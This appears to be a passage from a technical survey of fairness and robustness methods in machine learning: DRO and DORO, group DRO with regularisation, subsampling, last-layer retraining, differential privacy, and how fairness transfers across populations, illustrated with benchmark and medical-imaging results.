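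### When the worst cases are mistakes

An example can have a high loss because the network serves that person badly or because the label is wrong. DRO raises the example's weight in both cases. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

In *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) contrast DRO with robust statistics, the study of estimation from contaminated data. DRO assumes that the distribution may change after training, so it minimises the loss under the least favourable distribution. Robust statistics assumes that the data was contaminated before training, so it looks for the most favourable correction, which replaces DRO's inner maximum with a minimum. As a result, DRO gives more weight to an example with an extreme loss, while robust statistics gives it less.

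When Zhai and colleagues trained networks on COMPAS with CVaR or chi-squared DRO, the networks were less accurate than an ordinary one, both on average and for the worst group, and their accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained an ordinary network, removed the 200 examples with the highest losses, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049. After that, DRO performed well and was stable. Randomly flipping 20% of the remaining labels barely affected ordinary training, but it made both kinds of DRO much worse and unstable again. The label flipping is clearer evidence that noisy data harms DRO, because removing the hardest examples may also remove people whom the network serves badly.

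Their remedy, DORO, discards the fraction ε of each batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. In the example of 100 users, suppose the five majority members with losses of 2.0 have wrong labels. Discarding the top 5% removes them, and the worst tenth of the remaining users then consists entirely of minority members. But if the five highest losses belonged to badly served minority members, the same rule would remove them instead, because the two cases can't be distinguished from the losses alone.

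The table shows worst-group accuracy on COMPAS, CelebA (celebrity photographs) and CivilComments (online comments that people have labelled as toxic or not).

| | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 68.2% | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1% | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3% | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared DRO with DORO | 69.2% | 68.3% | 67.2% |

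DORO raised worst-group accuracy in all six comparisons, but for chi-squared DRO on CelebA the gain was well within the margin of error. Both kinds of plain DRO also reduced average accuracy on CelebA, from 95.0% with ordinary training to between 82% and 84%.

DORO's formal guarantee is weak for small groups. It limits the worst group's loss to the larger of three times the DORO objective and 3σ√(ε/(1 − ε))/α, where α is the group's share of the data, ε is the fraction of outliers, and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss. For a 10% group and 1% outliers, the second expression is about 3.0σ. The limit on the squared loss alone restricts the group's loss to at most σ/√α, or about 3.2σ, so the guarantee adds very little in this case.

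Adversarially reweighted learning is another way to limit the influence of wrong labels, because a simple weighting network can't easily fit errors that are scattered at random. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by flipping labels in the Adult data, with α set to 0.2 for DRO. The two methods performed almost equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong. DRO's performance then dropped sharply, since wrong labels can fill the entire worst fifth of the data at that level. Adversarially reweighted learning also got worse as the noise increased, so a simple weighting network only reduces the problem.

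Knowing the groups helps because a few wrong labels have little effect on a group's average loss. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) extends this idea to data without group labels, by inferring groups in a way that allows for outliers and then using those groups in a method such as group DRO. But averaging does not help when the mistakes are concentrated in one group. If staff have recorded 20% of the Greens' labels wrongly at random, even a perfect network will appear wrong about 20% of Greens. Group DRO will keep giving Greens extra weight, even though the network may have more room to improve for Blues.

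Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, note that DORO's training algorithm is not guaranteed to find a good solution. They give the first efficient method with proofs for data that are both contaminated and subject to a later shift. If a share ε of the training examples is corrupt, the error in the objective grows in proportion to √ε. The proofs cover models such as logistic regression, not neural networks. They represent the shift by moving the inputs a limited distance instead of reweighting people. For these models, the worst-case loss equals the ordinary average loss plus a penalty on the size of the model's weights. This penalty does not depend on how errors are distributed among people, so the result does not answer Hashimoto and colleagues' question about unknown groups.

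Zhai and colleagues trained DORO without group labels, but they chose the final network and its settings by worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels on the validation data. They tried several ways of choosing a network without these labels and found none satisfactory. The best settings also departed from the theory. The smallest group in CelebA made up about 0.8% of the data, so a developer following the theorem would set α to 0.008, but both versions of DORO had their best worst-group accuracy when α was 0.25. A developer who wants the highest accuracy for the worst group therefore needs examples with group labels to choose α.

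## Why does worst-group training fail in large networks, and what repairs it?

Group DRO puts more weight on whichever group has the highest training loss. A large network can bring every group's training loss close to zero, so that no group has a clearly higher loss than the others. Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO often did little better than ordinary training in this situation, and much better once they stopped the network from fitting its training data perfectly.

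### Three datasets with a misleading clue

Each of their three datasets contains a spurious correlation, in which a feature appears with the label in most training examples but is unrelated to what the label means.

The Waterbirds dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background is a misleading clue because 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

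In the CelebA photographs, sex is the clue to hair colour, and the 1,387 blond men are the smallest group.

MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs, and the network predicts whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain "no", "never", "nobody" or "nothing", so these words are a clue to the label. The smallest group among the 206,175 training pairs is the 1,521 in which the second sentence contains one of these words but still follows from the first.

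Sagawa and colleagues started from pretrained networks, ResNet-50 for images and BERT for sentences. The table shows worst-group accuracy on new data, with average accuracy in brackets.

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings, ERM | 60.0% (97.3%) | 41.1% (94.8%) | 65.7% (82.5%) |
| Standard settings, group DRO | 76.9% (97.4%) | 41.1% (94.7%) | 66.4% (82.0%) |
| Strong penalty, ERM | 21.3% (95.7%) | 37.8% (95.8%) | no benefit |
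| Strong penalty, group DRO | 84.6% (96.6%) | 86.7% (93.5%) | no benefit |
| Early stopping, ERM | 6.7% (93.8%) | 25.0% (94.6%) | 66.0% (82.8%) |
| Early stopping, group DRO | 86.0% (93.2%) | 88.3% (91.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Standard settings meant training for 300 passes through the Waterbirds data, 50 through CelebA and 20 through MultiNLI. Under these settings, group DRO gained 17 points on Waterbirds, but brought almost no improvement on MultiNLI and none on CelebA. Sagawa and colleagues say it brought no improvement, which overlooks the Waterbirds gain.

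### Nothing left to reweight

If a network has zero loss on every training example, its overall average loss and its worst group's average loss are both zero. Loss cannot be negative, so the network is already optimal for both ERM and group DRO. In practice, the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, but it gets close enough that the updates become tiny. Group DRO's weights also stop changing, because a loss of zero multiplies a group's weight by one. Fairness penalties fail in networks that memorise their data for the same reason.

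The gap between groups then appears only on new data. On CelebA, the ordinary network correctly classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group. It had probably memorised many of the blond men from incidental details, which don't help it classify other blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues tried two ways to prevent networks from fitting the training data perfectly. The first was a penalty on large weights, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. They raised λ from its usual 0.0001 to 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA. The second was to stop training early, after one pass through the images or three passes through the sentences.

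With the strong penalty, a network cannot fit every training example, and ERM made its errors in the small groups. Worst-group accuracy on the training data fell to 35.7% on Waterbirds and 40.4% on CelebA under ERM, but stayed at 97.5% and 93.4% under group DRO. Because the penalty also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, most of group DRO's advantage carried over to new images. On both image datasets, either repair lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy, so limiting the fit helps only when combined with an objective that protects small groups.

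Early-stopped group DRO lost 4.1 points of average accuracy on Waterbirds, 3.0 on CelebA and 1.1 on MultiNLI compared with standard ERM. A thousand photographs with CelebA's mix of groups would include eight or nine blond men. Group DRO would classify about four more of them correctly than ERM, but make about 30 more mistakes overall. A developer who cares about the worst group may accept this, but the average doesn't show how many people in the larger groups are misclassified as a result.

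### Allowing for group size

Even with the strong penalty, the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points less accurate on new images than on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Small groups are easier to memorise. Sagawa and colleagues therefore changed the objective to

min over θ, max over g: L_g(θ) + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in group g and C is a constant that the developer tunes. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training now has to bring the small group's loss about 0.23 below the large group's before the two count as equal. In ERM the same term would make no difference, because averaging it over the data gives a constant.

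Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by only 1.1 points. At C = 4 on Waterbirds, the adjustment was too strong and performance on the larger groups fell.

These results depended on validation data with group labels, which Sagawa and colleagues used to choose settings. For Waterbirds, they made the validation set more balanced than the training set. They warn that choosing settings by worst-group accuracy would be noisier if the validation set were as skewed as the training data.

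### Where the weights lead

The zero-loss argument shows that the same network can minimise both the ERM and group DRO objectives. But many networks fit the training data perfectly, so reweighting might still lead training to a better one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* that in some settings it does not. They considered every method that gives each example i a weight qᵢ at each step, with the weights summing to one, and then takes a step to lower the weighted loss. These methods include ERM, fixed group weights, CVaR and group DRO.

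The simplest case is a linear model with more weights than training examples. Its output f(x) is the sum of the inputs multiplied by the weights θ, and its loss is half the squared difference between f(x) and the label y. With a learning rate of μ, each step is

θ ← θ − μ Σ qᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) xᵢ.

The change in θ is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, whatever the values of qᵢ. If no training input is a linear combination of the others, exactly one θ both fits every label and differs from the starting point by such a sum. Any reweighting method that brings the training loss to zero must therefore end at that θ.

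Eight invented pictures show what this means for a small group. Three waterbirds are on water and one is on land, while three landbirds are on land and one is on water. The label is 1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. Each picture consists of ten numbers:

- the background, which is 1 for water and −1 for land
- a faint trace of the bird's shape, which is 0.2 for a waterbird and −0.2 for a landbird
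- eight numbers that each identify one training picture, being 1 for that picture and 0 for all others.

The last eight numbers stand for the incidental details that let a network memorise an image. If all ten weights start at zero, training ends with a weight of about 0.36 on the background and 1.00 on the shape, and the identifying numbers make up the difference for each training picture. A new picture has none of those details, so a new waterbird on land scores 0.2 × 1.00 − 0.36 = −0.16, and the model calls it a landbird. The model classifies all eight training pictures correctly but misclassifies every new bird on the less common background.

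Suppose the developer triples the weight of the two minority pictures, so all four groups count equally. After the first step, the background's contributions cancel out exactly and the model relies on shape, which gives the right answer for all four kinds of new picture. But the model then memorises the heavily weighted minority pictures faster than the others. The remaining errors come increasingly from the majority, so the model's weight on the background rises until it reaches 0.36, the same value as without reweighting. This is why early stopping can help. A strong penalty on the model's weights has a similar effect because it holds them near zero.

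Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide networks, where each weight moves so little during training that the output changes almost linearly with the weights. Their bound on the difference between a reweighted network and an ordinary one is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the width, so halving the bound takes a network 16 times as wide. They also showed that a weak penalty does not help, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

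The wide-network theorem assumes a fully connected network trained indefinitely with squared loss, small steps and a particular random initialisation. It also assumes that the example weights converge to positive values. With logistic loss, which is more common for classification, the parameters of a linear model grow without bound. Their direction converges to that of the max-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. This classifier does not depend on the example weights either. Zhai and colleagues could not extend this result to wide networks without adding a penalty.

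ResNet-50 and BERT do not meet these conditions, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the failure on CelebA, though it does explain it. Real training also stops before any such limit, and group DRO had a 17-point lead on Waterbirds after 300 passes. An effective penalty sometimes lowers training performance less than the theorem implies. Zhai and colleagues say that a penalty must significantly lower training performance to make a difference, but group DRO with the strong penalty still classified 99.1% of the Waterbirds training images correctly.

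Since the end point of training depends on the training inputs and the starting weights, Zhai and colleagues suggest more data and better pretraining as remedies. Another remedy is a loss function that requires a wider margin for small groups. However, Zhai (2025) concludes in *Contextures* that reweighting usually does not work as expected when the population changes.

### Throwing data away

Deleting pictures changes where training ends because training builds its solution from the pictures that remain. If the developer keeps only one picture from each of the four groups, the background weight ends at zero and the shape weight at 0.69. The model then correctly classifies new pictures from all four groups, however long training lasts.

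*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) tested this on real data by cutting every group down to the size of the smallest. For CelebA, that left 5,548 of the 162,770 images. The paper compared this method with group DRO and with group reweighting, which samples each group equally often. It also tested two methods that do not need group labels in training: class reweighting, which samples each label equally often, and Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra copies of the examples that a first network got wrong.

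The table shows worst-group accuracy. The last column gives the average across the four datasets when the researchers chose settings by average validation accuracy, as a developer without group labels would have to do.

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average | Average, no group labels in validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7% | 85.5% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% | 57.9% |
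| Just Train Twice | 75.6% | 85.6% | 67.5% | 67.8% | 74.1% | 54.4% |
| Class reweighting | 82.9% | 86.1% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% | 63.1% |
| Group reweighting | 84.3% | 87.6% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% | 61.2% |
| Group subsampling | 85.6% | 89.1% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 86.9% | 87.1% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% | 65.6% |

Subsampling came within two points of group DRO on average and took 5 minutes per pass through the data instead of 39. It was also the only method that hardly needed early stopping or a strong penalty. Without them, its average fell by 1.5 points, compared with 10.3 for group DRO and 12 for group reweighting, as expected from Zhai and colleagues' theory. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) supports subsampling with a proof for max-margin classifiers on data where extreme examples are fairly common. A larger group is likely to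 contain more extreme examples, which can push the boundary towards the smaller group. Subsampling removes this advantage by making the groups equal in size.

Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. ERM reached 79.7% accuracy on CelebA's worst group, compared with 41.1% in the earlier experiments. The wider search probably explains most of the difference, so some of group DRO's apparent advantage over ERM may come from careful tuning.

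Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, where it led by 8.4 points. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so a network has to learn other features for most of its answers. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing is too drastic for such a mild clue. Subsampling keeps only 9,126 of the 206,175 pairs, and losing that much data cancels out the benefit of balance. Sagawa and colleagues had similar trouble on MultiNLI, where group reweighting scored 64.8%, below ERM's 66.4%.

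Idrissi and colleagues also asked whether these benchmarks are too easy, since a few thousand photographs are enough for good results on CelebA. Subsampling worked on networks that had already learned general visual features from a much larger image collection. A developer who trains from scratch on medical records could lose much more by discarding 95% of them.

### Retraining only the last layer

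A network that misuses a clue may still have learned the right features. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson based their 2022 method, deep feature reweighting, on this idea. The developer trains a network with ERM, freezes the encoder and discards the last layer, then trains a new last layer on held-out examples, with equal numbers from every group. Only these held-out examples need group labels, and fitting one linear layer takes little computing time.

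Later work found that retraining the last layer could help even when the held-out examples were as unbalanced as the training data. That would have been a free improvement, with no group labels at all. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for an explanation. (LaBonte had led one of the studies that reported the effect.)

Neural collapse, the first suspected explanation, had not occurred even after more than three times the usual amount of training. In neural collapse, all training examples with the same label end up with nearly the same representation. The last layer would then receive only the average of each class, which the majority dominates, while the representations of fresh examples would still differ within each class.

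Next, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the first-stage training set and the held-out set. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and did harm when the balance was worse. A retrained network's worst-group accuracy closely followed that of a network trained entirely on data with the same balance as the held-out set. The correlation was above 0.9 on average for Waterbirds and CivilComments, though for CelebA it was as low as 0.35 at one setting. Average accuracy hardly changed.

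So most of the apparent improvement came from how the experiments were set up. One earlier gain on Waterbirds came from using the validation set, which Sagawa and colleagues had deliberately balanced. Other gains were measured against networks that a poor choice of class balancing had already made worse. A small balanced set is still useful, because it can repair a network that somebody else trained on unbalanced data.

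The technique cannot supply features that the encoder never learned. In the invented bird example, a new last layer could learn to use shape because shape was one of its inputs. If the encoder had discarded shape, retraining the last layer would not help. Hill and colleagues say there is still no good theoretical explanation of why ERM learns the right features alongside the misleading ones.

Most of these experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, and Hill and colleagues found the same pattern with Swin-Tiny, an image transformer, on Waterbirds and CelebA. All three models are small by the standards of 2026, so the results are weak evidence about today's large language models. The zero-loss argument may apply differently to models that generate text. Many sentences have several reasonable continuations, so a model that has not memorised its training text cannot bring the loss to zero. Group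 DRO therefore still has differences between groups to act on. Sagawa and colleagues make a similar point about a 2019 study by Oren and colleagues, which applied DRO to language modelling.

### Guessing the groups

Without group labels, a developer can treat a network's mistakes as a sign that an example belongs to a small group. If an ordinary network relies on the background, the waterbirds it gets wrong will mostly be the ones on land. Just Train Twice uses this idea, but in Idrissi and colleagues' tests it improved on ERM's average by only 0.6 points and did worse than ERM on CelebA.

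Automatic feature reweighting applies the same idea to the last layer. It weights each held-out example in proportion to exp(−γp), where p is the probability that the first network gave to the correct label and γ is a constant, with a further factor to balance the classes. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Hill and colleagues say the method succeeds because this weighting effectively balances the groups. But mislabelled examples also have low p, so the method probably has the same difficulty with wrong labels as DRO without groups.

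Balancing the classes is another indirect way to balance groups. Blond people make up 15% of CelebA, and 5.7% of them are men. When blond and dark hair count equally, blond men's share of the total weight rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. This can work only if the small groups belong to uncommon classes. MultiNLI's three classes are already the same size. When Hill and colleagues retrained the last layer there without group labels, none of the versions they tried did better than ERM.

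Hill and colleagues expect that last-layer methods without group labels will still do no better than retraining on a set balanced with true group labels. Even methods that guess the groups in training usually rely on group labels for validation. When Idrissi and colleagues removed the validation labels, every method lost at least 10 points on average, and Just Train Twice lost nearly 20. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a network than for training it. A developer who can label only a few thousand people should therefore label the validation set first.

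### Wrong groups and small intersections

A low error rate in the group labels can badly distort a small group. CelebA's training set has 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. If 1% of the sex labels were wrong at random, about 229 women would end up among the blond men and make up 14% of that group. At an error rate of 5%, they would make up 46%. The network does well on blond women, so the measured average loss for blond men would be too low and group DRO would give them too little weight. Konti and colleagues mention a 2023 method by Ghosal and Li that treats group membership as a probability instead of a fact.

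Group DRO can tolerate some errors in the choice of attribute. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the CelebA experiment using "wearing lipstick" in place of sex, and added four unrelated attributes (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Combining these five attributes with hair colour gave 64 groups. Accuracy on the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when group DRO used sex itself and 37.8% for ERM. However, lipstick is a very good proxy for sex in photographs of celebrities, and few protected attributes have such a good proxy.

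Groups can also be too broad. CivilComments labels comments for mentions of eight identities, including Black, Muslim and LGBT people, but researchers often merge these labels into a single attribute for group DRO. Training can then raise the weight of all toxic or all harmless comments that mention any of these identities, but not of only the harmless comments that mention Muslims.

Splitting the groups more finely leaves too few people in each. Every additional yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so four more would divide the 1,387 blond men into 16 groups with an average of 87 members, which a large network can easily memorise. Validation becomes unreliable too. If a network is right 80% of the time in each of 64 groups, and the validation set has 20 people from each, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 57% by chance alone. A developer who chooses the network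 with the highest worst-group accuracy will therefore often choose one that scored well by luck.

### Groups and privacy

The conflict between group DRO and differential privacy is also worst for small groups. Private training limits each person's influence and adds random noise to every update, so a very small group can have little effect on the result even if the objective gives it a high weight. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues measured the damage on three datasets at a strict privacy setting. The first was a set of handwritten digits in which they had made the digit 8 rare. The second was CelebA, with the same four groups, but the network predicted sex instead of hair colour. The third was a set of bank account applications, grouped by whether the application was fraudulent and whether the applicant was over or under 50.

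| Worst-group accuracy with differential privacy | Digits | CelebA | Bank fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary private training | 20.4% | 16.7% | 0.9% |
| Higher loss weights for the worst groups | 62.8% | 28.3% | 44.9% |
| More examples from the worst groups, with adjusted limits | 75.2% | 64.4% | 46.3% |

The paper's own method, in the last row, did best on every dataset. But its worst-group accuracy on bank fraud is 46.3%, below the 50% that a coin toss would achieve in every group, so the model is still unusable for that group despite the improvement.

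The privacy guarantee covers a person's features and label but not their group. This is a serious gap when the protected attribute is something people want to keep private, such as their religion or a disability. In the CelebA and bank-fraud tests, groups were defined partly by the label, so anyone who learned a person's group would also know their label, including whether an application was fraudulent.

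## What happens when the model meets a different population?

Hiding a protected attribute can make a network more accurate only if the network is used on a different population from the one it was trained on. Jones and colleagues proved a version of this for idealised networks. Adversarial debiasing may therefore improve accuracy at a new hospital even if it could only reduce accuracy at the original one. In practice, the fairness gains that developers measure on data from the training population often shrink or reverse in other populations, depending on how they differ.

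### Why removal needs a shift

Let X_C be the features caused by a condition and X_A the features caused by the protected attribute A. As before, a population is unbiased if X_A adds nothing to the prediction of the label Y once X_C is known. Let Z_ERM be the representation that ordinary training produces, and Z_fair one that is independent of A.

The proof uses two definitions:

- Removal is effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute and fair training does not. In the training population, I(A; Z_ERM) > I(A; Z_fair) = 0.
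- Removal is harmless if the fair representation carries as much information about the label as the whole input does. In the test population, I(Y; Z_fair) = I(Y; X_C, X_A).

The first lemma is that fair training can remove information about the attribute only if the training population is biased. In an unbiased population, X_A does not help predict the label, so a well-trained ordinary network ignores it and encodes nothing about the attribute, which leaves fair training nothing to remove.

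The second lemma is that harmless removal requires an unbiased test population. The information in the whole input splits into two parts:

I(Y; X_C, X_A) = I(Y; X_C) + I(Y; X_A | X_C).

A fair representation can use only X_C, so it carries at most the first part. It can match the total only if the second part is zero, which is the definition of an unbiased population.

If the training and test populations have the same distribution, removal cannot be both effective and harmless, because that distribution would have to be both biased and unbiased. Effective removal must therefore lose some information about the label unless the population changes.

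The proof assumes that an ordinary network encodes exactly the features it needs and ignores the rest, an idealisation that supposes unlimited data. Jones and colleagues accept that a network trained on too little data may encode X_A even when it is useless. Removing X_A could then help even without distribution shift, by mildly regularising training.

The proof also assumes, not always correctly, that a representation independent of the attribute cannot use X_A at all. In the small invented dataset of Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, the debiased score took the attribute as an input but was still independent of it, because the attribute cancelled out a proxy. The proof's conclusion holds without this assumption. If a fair representation is harmless, it contains enough information to calculate the label's probability given the whole input, so this probability must also be independent of the attribute.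 An ordinary network that kept only this probability would have encoded nothing about the attribute, and removal would not have been effective.

The theorem does not give the size of the loss, which may be small. It is also not an objection to equalising approval rates if the developer values equal rates in themselves and accepts lower accuracy.

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) treats every fairness problem as a distribution shift. An expert decides which causal paths in the data are unfair, and the fairest model is then the one that performs best on a population without those paths, even if that population is hypothetical. This makes the developer's aim explicit, but if the unfair differences persist among a hospital's current patients, a model designed for the hypothetical population may diagnose them less accurately.

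### Three injected biases

Jones and colleagues tested their theory on two datasets of chest X-rays (CheXpert and MIMIC), two of skin images (HAM10000 and Fitzpatrick17k) and one of retinal photographs (PAPILA). The networks predicted whether a patient had any of the recorded diseases. The protected attribute was sex, age, race or skin type, which gave eleven combinations of dataset and attribute.

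The researchers treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions. Each time, they altered half of the positive cases in one group: women, non-white patients, patients aged 60 or over, or patients with darker skin. For presentation bias they made the images less sharp, for prevalence bias they deleted the cases, and for annotation bias they relabelled them as negative. They trained an ordinary network, an adversarial one and a class-conditional adversarial one on the original data and each biased version, using five random seeds each, for 660 training runs in total.

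When the training and test data both came from the original version, removal either lowered each group's accuracy or left it about the same in every combination. Accuracy fell most where subgroup separability was lowest.

Subgroup separability is how easily a classifier can predict the protected attribute from the raw input. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023), by three of the same researchers, introduced the idea to this field. According to the *Primer*, the AUROC for predicting the attribute ranged from 0.642 to 0.986 across the eleven combinations. Sex was hardest to predict from retinal photographs and easiest from chest X-rays.

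The researchers then took the networks trained on biased data and tested them on the unaltered images. Removal helped the disadvantaged group only when the bias was in presentation and separability was high, and then by a few percentage points at most. It brought little benefit under the other two biases. Where separability was low, it substantially reduced accuracy for both groups.

Averaged over the three biases, removal did better as separability rose. Kendall's τ, which measures how far two rankings agree, was 0.600 for the unaltered group (p = 0.0099) and 0.564 for the altered group (p = 0.0165). Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven combinations, the more separable combination had the better result in 44 for the unaltered group and 43 for the altered group.

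Jones and colleagues suggest that when an attribute is hard to predict from an image, the features that reveal it overlap with the signs of disease, so removing those features damages the signs of disease too. The type of image is another possible explanation, because the six most separable combinations all use chest X-rays. Thirty of the 55 comparisons are between an X-ray combination and one of the others. If removal worked better on X-rays and separability made no further difference, τ would still average about 0.55.

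Base rates may partly explain why removal failed under prevalence and annotation bias. Deleting or relabelling half of one group's positive cases lowers that group's recorded base rate, so an adversary that removes information about the group must also remove some information about the disease. Blurring images does not change base rates. But the class-conditional adversary, which does not have this conflict, showed the same overall pattern, so base rates cannot be the whole explanation.

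These experiments are also better evidence about adversarial training than about true invariance. Jones and colleagues chose settings at which the adversary was about as accurate as always guessing the larger group, but this does not prove that the attribute was gone. In Parikh and colleagues' X-ray experiments, attackers could still recover sex almost perfectly after adversarial training.

Injected biases only roughly imitate real ones. Jones and colleagues added one bias at a time, to randomly chosen patients, in datasets that probably had biases already. A hospital that diagnoses women later, for example, would have records with several biases at once, and these would affect some women more than others.

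Separability also determines how a bias spreads in an ordinary network. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of sick men and sick women, and the records wrongly list half of the sick women as healthy. A network that can tell women from men learns to underdiagnose women, but one that can't learns from a single population in which a quarter of sick patients have the wrong label, so it underdiagnoses everyone. The gap between the groups may then be close to zero even though both get worse care. This fits the 2023 paper's warning that group fairness measures may be unsuitable for data with low separability.

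*Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) examined wrong labels in a study of breast density on mammograms. It found that group size and how easily the groups could be told apart each had a distinct effect on fairness. Choosing the decision threshold with biased labels could also substantially harm one or all groups if the mislabelled group was a large majority or the groups could not be told apart.

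### What a change in base rate breaks

Suppose two groups of patients are equally large, and in each group a shadow appears on the scans of 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. A network's representation encodes only whether the shadow is present, and the network flags everyone who has it. At first, 30% of each group is sick. The shadow then appears in 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 10% = 34% of both groups, so the representation has marginal invariance. It also has class-conditional invariance, because the shadow is equally common in both groups among patients with the same label.

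The base rate in the second group then rises to 50%, while the network stays the same.

| | First group | Second group, before | Second group, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Patients flagged | 34% | 34% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Flagged patients who are sick | 79% | 79% | 90% |

The parity gap has grown from zero to 16 points. An attacker that guesses "second group" for every patient with a shadow and "first group" for everyone else is now right 58% of the time, up from 50%. The model no longer satisfies marginal invariance, but it still satisfies class-conditional invariance and equalised odds exactly. It is also no longer calibrated, since its score of 0.79 for flagged patients is 11 points too low in the second group.

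Parikh and colleagues prove the general rule. Let P be the old population and Q the new one, with p_a as the new base rate in group a. If people with the same group and label still have the same distribution of inputs, then

Q(Z | A = a) = p_a P(Z | Y = 1, A = a) + (1 − p_a) P(Z | Y = 0, A = a).

When one group's base rate p_a changes, the mixture changes but its two class-conditional parts do not. Class-conditional invariance depends only on those parts, so it still holds, but marginal invariance can fail because it depends on the whole mixture.

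The researchers checked this by training on data with equal base rates and testing on data where the groups' base rates differed by increasing amounts. With marginal alignment, the parity gap grew from 0.02 to 0.19. With class-conditional alignment, the equalised odds gap stayed small, falling from 0.05 to 0.03, while the parity gap grew from 0.01 to 0.32. The calibration gap also grew. Because the researchers changed the base rates by removing examples, the theorem's assumption held by design. The test therefore confirms the theorem but does not show how often real populations meet that assumption.

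Some real changes in base rate would violate the assumption that scans with a given label keep the same distribution within each group. Parikh and colleagues give the example of new diagnostic criteria that suit one group better. Such criteria would probably add milder cases to that group's positive label, which would change its typical positive scan. Equalised odds could then fail even for a representation that had perfect class-conditional invariance in training.

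Pfohl and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about differences between groups within one population. If the groups differ only in base rate, any model that does not receive the protected attribute has the same true and false positive rates in both. This is not guaranteed if the model uses the attribute. It is also not guaranteed, even for the best possible model, if the disease looks different in each group.

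### A network that seemed fair until it reached Colombia

Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions that are each sufficient for a fixed model's fairness measure to carry over from one population to another.

| What carries over | Condition |
|---|---|
| Error rate among people with the same inputs | Those inputs go with the same mix of labels in both populations |
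| Parity gap | Within each group, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations |
| Equalised odds gap | Among people with the same group and label, the inputs have the same distribution in both populations |

If only the mix of groups changes, the parity gap and the equalised odds gap both stay the same. If one group's base rate also changes, the parity gap may change, but the equalised odds gap can stay the same. A new camera can change either gap because it changes the images.

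Researchers trained a network on 12,024 cases from a service that diagnoses skin conditions remotely in two US states. They counted a prediction as correct if the right condition was among the network's top three. On new cases from the same service, the largest difference in accuracy between age groups was 1.05 points. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, it was 12.86 points. The network had no special fairness training, and an ordinary test for age bias would not have revealed the larger gap.

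Schrouff and colleagues compared the patients, the diagnoses and the images in turn, reweighting the data at each step to adjust for differences they had already identified. They found that all three had changed. The Colombian patients were older, with a median age of 44 instead of 40. Three diagnoses had significantly different frequencies even after adjustment for age and sex. The images also differed between the two populations for patients of the same age, sex and diagnosis. None of the three conditions in the table held, so fairness was not guaranteed to transfer.

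Their second case shows that a fairness correction can make a model less fair in a new population. They trained a network on 17,641 patients from general intensive care units at a Boston hospital to predict stays of more than three days, then tested it on 10,442 patients from the hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both settings, but the model's accuracy for patients aged 45 to 64 was below average in the general units and above average in the cardiac units.

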